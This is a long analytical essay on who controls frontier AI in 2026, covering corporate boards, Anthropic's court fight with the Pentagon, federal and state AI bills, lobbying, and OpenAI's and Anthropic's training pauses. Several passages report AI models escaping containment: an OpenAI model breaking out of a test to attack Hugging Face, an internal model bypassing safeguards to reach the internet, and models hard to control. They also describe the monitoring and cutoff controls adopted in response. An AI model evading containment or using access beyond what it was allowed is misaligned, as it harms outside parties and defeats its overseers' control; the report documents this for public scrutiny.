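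The clearest evidence would be a public case in which Altman wanted to release a profitable model, Kolter's committee refused, and the model stayed unreleased until its safeguards improved. What happened to the committee's members afterward would matter just as much. If Kolter and Christiano still had their seats a year later, other directors would learn that they could refuse too. They would draw the opposite lesson if OpenAI quietly replaced the two, since most of the directors who fired Altman in 2023 also lost their seats.

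Effective directors may seldom need to refuse anything, because a chief executive who expects a refusal will change his plans first. A committee that has never halted a release may therefore be either powerful or useless. OpenAI could help show which by publishing dated records of how often the committee asked for more tests or stronger safeguards, how long each launch waited as a result, and what management had planned before the committee saw it. It could begin with Astra. The California agreement already requires the company to report publicly every year on progress toward its mission. As the first deadline approached, Not For Private Gain (2026) listed what such a report should contain.

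Anthropic could publish its trust agreement, including the terms on which shareholders may dissolve the trust. It could also require management to bring any release above a stated level of risk to the board. The public would learn more from a trustee's explanation of one disagreement with Amodei than from another description of the voting rules. No dispute between the trust and the founders has become public, and the employee vote remains untested.

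The rules also have to stay in place when they become a burden to the company. OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework just as Astra neared the framework's highest danger level. New evidence can be a good reason to change a rule, and the old framework may have been badly designed. But if the chief executive approves the new version, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it improves the rules or lets the company avoid them. A company could address that suspicion by letting a body he does not control approve any change that loosens a limit, and by delaying the change until the model in question has met the old limit.

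## Would governments be safer in charge?

A government can order a chief executive to stop a training run and send the police if he refuses. No company director can do that, so people who doubt that companies can restrain their own leaders usually turn to the state. Others think the state is the worst institution to control superintelligence, because it already has an army.

### Elections, courts and force

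Voters can remove a president, courts can overturn an official's decision, and a legislature can question officials under oath and cut their funding. These checks are often slow, but the public has some part in them, whereas it has no vote on who sits on OpenAI's board.

Another reason to prefer state control is that the owner of a controllable superintelligence might be able to defeat an army, or at least disable the computers the army depends on. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force in its territory. If a company owned the superintelligence, the elected government would rule only as long as the company allowed.

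But the same monopoly makes a government with superintelligence frightening, because a dishonest government can imprison people, not just cheat them as a dishonest company can. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 employees and nearly twice as many informers to watch 16 million people. AI could do most of that listening and reading, without the reluctance an informer might feel about reporting a neighbor.

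A governing party could misuse AI without staging a coup. It could have regulators favor the companies that help the party and punish those that criticize it. Elections would continue, but the opposition would find them harder to win.

### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the best test so far of whether governments would be safer in charge. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

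American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

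In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on killing without supervision and on surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

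On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called his concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to agree. If it refused, he would either label the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both a danger to the military and essential to it.

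Amodei refused. On Friday afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". FLI had used almost the same phrase in its 2023 pause letter to ask for more limits on AI, while Hegseth was demanding fewer.

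### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures that month and ruled against most of them on August 27.

The law at issue before Lin covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. The government first claimed that Anthropic could alter Claude or shut it off in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin did not believe that this was the real reason for the designation. The day after Hegseth signed it, his under secretary, Emil Michael, had e-mailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

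Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had given the company no chance to respond first. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. She also accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes.

Hegseth's order had forbidden contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but the government had already narrowed it in court. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

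On September 25, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorized. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, as Huamani explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the wider ban.

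Part of the majority's reasoning would apply to any AI company. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit the models that the Pentagon buys from Anthropic's rivals, and in California the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than those models. Anthropic differed from its rivals in that officials had stopped trusting it during an argument over what they could do with its product.

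On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, although Congress's statements show it had other threats in mind. The full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it will probably rehear this case too. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon has meanwhile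 stopped using Claude.

### Should a company set such limits?

Common Dreams quotes Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, making the case against Anthropic: "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms". Elected leaders, unlike Amodei, are accountable for a war. A general who relies on an AI system needs to know that it will work in an emergency its maker didn't foresee.

Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them, in real time, for an exception to either limit. If that is accurate, an officer under missile attack might have had to call Anthropic for permission. Anthropic wrote in March that it had never believed a private company should take part in operational decisions and that its two limits concerned only broad areas of use. Michael's account is one side's memory of a negotiation, but if Anthropic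 did have to approve each exception, it would have had a role in operations.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, concedes that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". He objects to a supplier that sells the military something essential and keeps control over lawful uses of it. He and Lin disagree less than his criticism of her ruling suggests, since both would let Anthropic refuse and let the Pentagon buy from another supplier. They differ on how much the Pentagon may do to a company after it refuses.

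Anthropic's supporters answer that "lawful" permits too much. American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. Until recently nobody had the staff to combine such records into a file on every citizen, so Congress had little reason to forbid it. The main American rule on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. If the law does not yet restrict a use of AI, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit on it.

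Many people in the industry took Anthropic's side. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google workers asked their company for similar limits. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. A group of retired senior officers also filed in support, though they presumably do not want software companies to control military decisions.

Anthropic's limits were narrower than some of the praise for them implied, because they allowed the military to use Claude to help people choose targets. In June Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know whether Claude had been used in an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines. Amnesty International says the strike killed 156 people, 120 of them children.

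One company's refusal is also a weak protection for the public. The Pentagon wanted a model without these limits and got one from OpenAI within hours. If every frontier company had refused, the limits would have held, but a few executives really would have had a veto over an elected government. Anthropic was right to refuse work it thought its product could not do safely, and the Pentagon was entitled to go elsewhere. But Congress, not Anthropic or the Pentagon, should decide whether the government may put all Americans under surveillance, and it has not done so.

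### Forms of public control

"Government control" can mean very different arrangements. The most familiar is **licensing**, under which a company needs a public authority's approval before it builds or releases something dangerous, such as a nuclear reactor. An AI company would have to prove that its model is safe, but officials would have to understand the model well enough to judge the proof. Licensing also gives officials power over any company they dislike, and the Anthropic dispute shows that this danger is real.

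Government evaluators can work inside the companies, much as federal inspectors are stationed at American nuclear plants. They would see a model before the public did, including while only staff were using it, and wouldn't have to rely on a report the company had edited. Inspectors who spend years at one site may adopt the company's views, so regulators have to rotate them.

Under **liability**, a company doesn't need permission in advance, but it has to pay for the harm its models do. This gives it a reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. If it is worth $1 trillion, it loses no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one. And if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to sue.

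Under **state ownership**, the government would build superintelligence itself. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AGI program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Such a program would remove shareholders and the pressure to release products. It would also let the same officials build the system, judge whether it is safe and decide how to use it, with no outside supplier who could refuse. The original Manhattan Project was so secret that Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president, and he used the bomb twice within four months of taking office.

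An **international body** could keep any single government from making the final decisions. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested one in May 2023, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors can report violations, but they can't make a government comply. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

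State ownership looks like the worst of these options for anyone worried about the concentration of power, because the government would both build the models and regulate them. If a public authority can refuse a model but does not own one, the developer and the regulator remain separate, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress has mostly talked about regulating AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals on frontier AI that members had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone other than the developer evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in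 how many decisions they would take away from executives.

| Decision | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model | The company decides, but the government can block a dangerous model | The company needs approval first | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| Who evaluates the model | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the company |
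| How fast capabilities may grow | The company decides | The company decides | The government can set limits |

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would take the least power from chief executives. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so they would still choose how much risk to accept, but they could no longer be certain that nobody could stop them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would take away their final decision on whether to release an AI model.

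The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, with evaluators testing a model before the company's own staff could use it, a step that executives now control almost alone. The government could also require companies to maintain meaningful human oversight and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim points out that this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models harm outsiders by doing something nobody intended, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

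Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. Executives would keep most of these decisions until then, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt work. The act is still a discussion draft. It is the only bipartisan proposal of the three, with one Republican backer.

Even so, the politics have moved quickly. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte wrote a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte sponsored the first FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the December proposals would override stronger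 state laws such as California's, and Obernolte has not signed on to the revised version of the act.

The companies are also trying to shape the law. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. This is a critic's reading of a leaked draft. But Amodei has said that governments should restrain his industry, so people can fairly judge him by the restraint he proposes when his company drafts a bill.

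### Washington, Beijing and Brussels

Trump's position changes often. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave America far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

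His administration is stricter than that last remark suggests. Hashim and colleagues report that the Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They also describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as formalizing what the administration already does. If they are right, officials have a power over releases that no act of Congress defines, and a company refused approval would have trouble proving that the officials had broken a rule. A president who creates such a system by announcement can also end it that way.

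China has had a form of licensing since 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public, and the rules require the chatbots' output to uphold "core socialist values". The government can use the same procedure to screen for dangerous abilities and for unwelcome opinions. The news site ifeng reported that in November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of a system. Chinese executives have less freedom to defy their government than Altman or Amodei, but Chinese citizens can't vote that government out.

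The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and order a model off the market, but they don't need its approval before a release. The act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not have helped in a dispute like Anthropic's.

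### Which checks would have to hold

Governments would be safer than companies if courts could stop them from misusing AI and officials obeyed. Officials have obeyed courts even in wartime. In 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later, and he gave them back. The Trump administration also complied with Lin's order for more than five months while it contested the order in court. But judges often defer to a government that invokes a war. The Supreme Court did so in 1944, when it upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. In April 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Anthropic's designation partly because the country was in "an active military conflict".

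To check a government, courts and legislatures also have to know what it is doing. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency secretly collected the phone records of most Americans. The public found out only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the documents. Within two years an appeals court had found the program illegal and Congress had voted to end it. The checks worked once people knew, but that took more than a decade and depended on a leak for which Snowden is still wanted. If a government had replaced its contractors with AI, there might be no one to leak such documents.

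A regulator would need some protection from the president too. All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. Congress could require published standards, written reasons for every refusal and a quick appeal to a judge. Those rules would make it harder to block a critic's model or approve a donor's without good reason.

Nobody has tested any of these checks on a government that had far more capable AI than everyone else. The closest evidence would be a regulator that survived blocking a model from a company the president favored, or officials who complied when a court overturned a refusal aimed at a company he disliked. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing of the September ruling, and that may give an earlier answer. If the ruling stands, officials can shut a company out of defense work because they no longer trust it, and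 Congress would have to decide whether to let the same administration license that company's models too.

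## Does pressure change what the companies do?

Congress has not yet passed any of the bills that would let a regulator refuse a model. For now, people who want the frontier companies to change must rely on state laws, publicity, elections and the companies' own staff. Campaigners think this pressure works and that more would work better, while skeptics think the companies' leaders adopt the campaigners' vocabulary but keep building.

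The effect of pressure is easy to overrate, because a company that gives way after a protest might have done the same thing anyway, so it helps to ask in each case what the company would have done without pressure. The kind of change also matters. Executives can change their wording, by endorsing caution in speeches and essays; their procedures, by adding tests, monitors and outside inspectors; or their pace, by building more powerful models later than planned. A slower pace usually costs a company the most, and it is what people who fear superintelligence mostly want.

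### California and New York

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut down these models, to hire outside auditors, and to withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. It would also have let the state sue a developer whose model caused a disaster.

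OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should write the rules. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

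The companies got the veto they wanted, but their opposition may not have been the only reason for it. Nancy Pelosi and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, neither of whom ran a frontier AI company, also opposed the bill, and Newsom might have vetoed it on their advice alone.

He then asked a group of experts, including Li, what the state should do instead. They recommended more transparency, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue:

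- They must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.
- They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.
- They must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that only their own staff use.
- They may not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and they must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

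Nobody can use SB 53 to stop a release. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company subject to it.

The leading companies would probably have published frameworks without the law, since they had promised to at the 2024 Seoul summit, but they could have dropped them at any time. Now OpenAI breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, and it must publicly explain why when it rewrites it. The law also created new duties to report incidents and protect staff, so it did change procedure. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency laws like this were not enough, but had been all that seemed possible.

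New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to model it more closely on California's law. The amended law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no company has had to obey it yet.

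Advocates of regulation got a law passed in both states, but opponents succeeded in removing the provision that could have stopped a release. Industry lobbying was only part of the reason, but the companies were left with duties they could meet without slowing down.

### Money and subpoenas

Opponents of state AI laws have also tried to block them altogether. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. The next month, a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants one national framework for AI instead of 50 sets of state rules. A super PAC is a political group that can raise and spend unlimited money if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

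Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The Brockmans gave $25 million to Leading the Future and the same amount to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. OpenAI has said that it does not itself give to super PACs. Meta has its own political groups, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

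The first politician Leading the Future set out to defeat was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Such spending can work even when the target wins, because it can deter other legislators who fear that sponsoring a similar bill might bring them a well-funded opponent. Outsiders can also use it to check what executives say. On November 30, 2026, Brockman and Altman called for shared safety standards, but Brockman has also paid for a campaign against Bores, who wrote binding ones. Brockman could answer that he wants national standards.

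Supporters of AI regulation also have money, though less than its opponents. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation. Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, lead the group, which has no connection with the polling company Public First. Anthropic would probably find strict safety rules easier to meet than some of its rivals would, so the donation is partly in its own interest. Still, it gave money to help elect people who might restrict it, which most companies don't do.

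Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026. Reuters reported that investors worried the result would slow data center construction. Lotz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that calls for new restrictions on AI are growing as the balance of power in Washington shifts. The result does not show whether the AI industry's campaign spending worked, because Leading the Future supports candidates of both parties and voters had many other concerns.

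OpenAI has also used the courts. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy went to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit campaigning for SB 53, and served him with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company demanded his private messages about the bill, among other things. Calvin accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode, and that deputies routinely deliver subpoenas. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Kwon added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had asked for it to match other rules.

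Kwon's explanation justifies asking about Encode's funding much better than it justifies demanding Calvin's messages about a state bill, because the bill had little to do with whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

The subpoena did not stop SB 53, which became law the following month, but it could still discourage smaller groups. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project and received a similar demand, said that insurers refused to cover his organization because of it. Unlike OpenAI, a nonprofit with a handful of employees cannot afford to pay lawyers for years.

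### The dismissal of three researchers

Employees have advantages over outside campaigners because they can see what is happening inside the company and the company needs them. In 2023, OpenAI's staff forced the board to reinstate Sam Altman. In October 2026, OpenAI showed what can happen to a few employees who act without the rest.

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company told the Associated Press that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and he replied that talking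 to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that OpenAI's messages to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work. The key question is whether OpenAI would have fired someone who handled equally sensitive information the same way for a commercial reason, and only OpenAI has the records that would show this.

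SB 53 might not help the researchers even if Korbak is right. It protects staff who report a danger to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people in the company with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, although the employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 wanted independent experts included.

A month after the dismissals, OpenAI invited METR and three other organizations to examine its models from inside the company. OpenAI was under greater pressure to do this from outside the company than from the three researchers. In September Amodei had promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and he later pointed out that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. OpenAI would probably have let METR in even if it had never fired anyone. It may also prefer working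 with evaluators on agreed terms to hearing from its staff informally.

On November 24 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. Axios did not say how many employees held these views, and staff who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But if the report is accurate, leaders who ignored these employees would risk losing the people they need to build the next model.

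### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. The order of events in August is the best evidence of what caused the first pause.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | An OpenAI model escapes a test and breaks into Hugging Face |
| August 7 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra has critical cyber abilities, and slows work on it |
| August 10 | Senator Bernie Sanders demands that the companies pause |
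| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| September 3 | OpenAI launches Astra |

In *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, quoting their own safety pledges and warning that the Senate would act if they did not. After OpenAI's announcement, TechSpot asked in *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* how much this threat had influenced the company.

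Pressure from Sanders cannot have caused the first slowdown, because *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported it three days before he wrote. It may have encouraged OpenAI to do more, or to publicize its actions more. But his threat was weak, because he belonged to the Senate minority and could not make the Senate act. OpenAI also had a more serious incident to answer for than Anthropic and Meta. Those two companies had disclosed hacks by their own AI, but only OpenAI's model had broken out of a closed test, according to *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026). The developers of the other models had given them internet access, on purpose or by mistake.

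OpenAI said it made its decision because of the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones. It also suspended research in which frontier models could run code or use the internet, then restarted some of it under tighter controls. A new monitoring system was meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff could not rule out a real breach within another 30 minutes, they had to stop the work. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

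Campaigners had asked OpenAI to pause since March 2023, but three years of letters and blockades never led it to stop training. An attack by its own model on another company, Hugging Face, prompted it to stop some of its training within weeks. Publicity probably still mattered, because Hugging Face knew about the attack and OpenAI could not deal with it privately. If the model had damaged only OpenAI's own computers, the company might have repaired the test environment and carried on.

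OpenAI's second pause began on September 20, the day of another escape, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. An internal model had bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. Altman was due to speak to the Security Council on September 23 to warn about losing control of AI, which gave him an extra reason to look careful, but the escape is enough to explain the pause.

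The new procedures lasted longer than the pauses. OpenAI said in November that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pauses' effect on OpenAI's pace is much harder to determine. Together they lasted about 25 days, but they covered different work, and staff could do other research in the meantime. OpenAI launched Astra 16 days after announcing the first pause. TechSpot noted in August that the company had not said when its slowdown began or when it would return to normal. Without a schedule, outsiders cannot tell how much later anything arrived.

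### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is easier to measure because Amodei gave dates. Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He thereby admitted that it had not been ready to train the model safely by its own new standard. The security he wanted to improve was the protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

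The delay was a real sacrifice for Anthropic. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment projects. It announced the delay and the staff moves less than two weeks after its shares began trading, even though its new public shareholders might not like them.

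But the delay may do very little to postpone the danger, since Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, entered the delay into the group's model of how AI speeds up its own development. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median result in which dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

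Amodei can still be right that the delay is substantial for Anthropic, since a company that falls six weeks behind its rivals can lose customers and staff. Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI will exist, and a delay that badly hurts one company can still give everyone else only a few more days to prepare.

Amodei's other measure, a waiting period, may do more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. The table shows the estimated effects of both waits, assuming that companies kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress.

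| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
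| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the rest come from Lifland. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they do not confirm each other. Lifland calls his numbers highly uncertain, and he favors a full pause, which gives him some reason to find smaller measures inadequate. Even so, the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of about 15 for a six-week delay in pretraining to postpone dangerous AI by six weeks.

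The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing only from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. His metaphor assumes that the cliff is close, and Amodei would answer that good steering makes a slower speed safe.

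Amodei says that Anthropic delayed training on its own initiative. FLI's statement against the company appeared on November 18 and the Axios report on November 24, both in the month when training was supposed to start, so Anthropic may have decided before either. Worried employees are a more likely influence than outside critics. Amodei believes that recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, so he has a commercial reason to keep them convinced. But nobody has shown that staff demanded the delay, and the simplest explanation is that Amodei sincerely wanted the slower pace he had been arguing for since September.

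### More caution, little delay

The leaders have changed their wording a great deal. Karpf notes that when Amodei came to support a slowdown in September, Altman and Musk both responded favorably. Amodei did not credit his critics with changing his mind, and the others could agree with him without giving anything up.

Changes in wording can still be useful, because other people can hold the leaders to what they said. Sanders based his letter on the companies' own pledges. California took the frameworks that companies had promised voluntarily and made them binding. Amodei now writes that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" for the states, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz quotes this passage and strongly agrees with it. If Anthropic lobbies for a weaker bill, its opponents can cite the passage against it.

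The evidence of change is strongest for the companies' procedures. Companies now have to report incidents, outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI trains its strongest models without live internet access. State legislators and the White House are partly responsible for these changes. OpenAI would probably have tightened its containment after the summer's incidents even without outside pressure, because it had its own secrets to protect.

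The pace of development has changed least. OpenAI did pause and Anthropic did delay, but each company chose how long to wait, and there is no proof that any outsider made either wait longer. In September, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 60-day wait he now proposes would gain about four months, and Anthropic has so far committed to 14 days.
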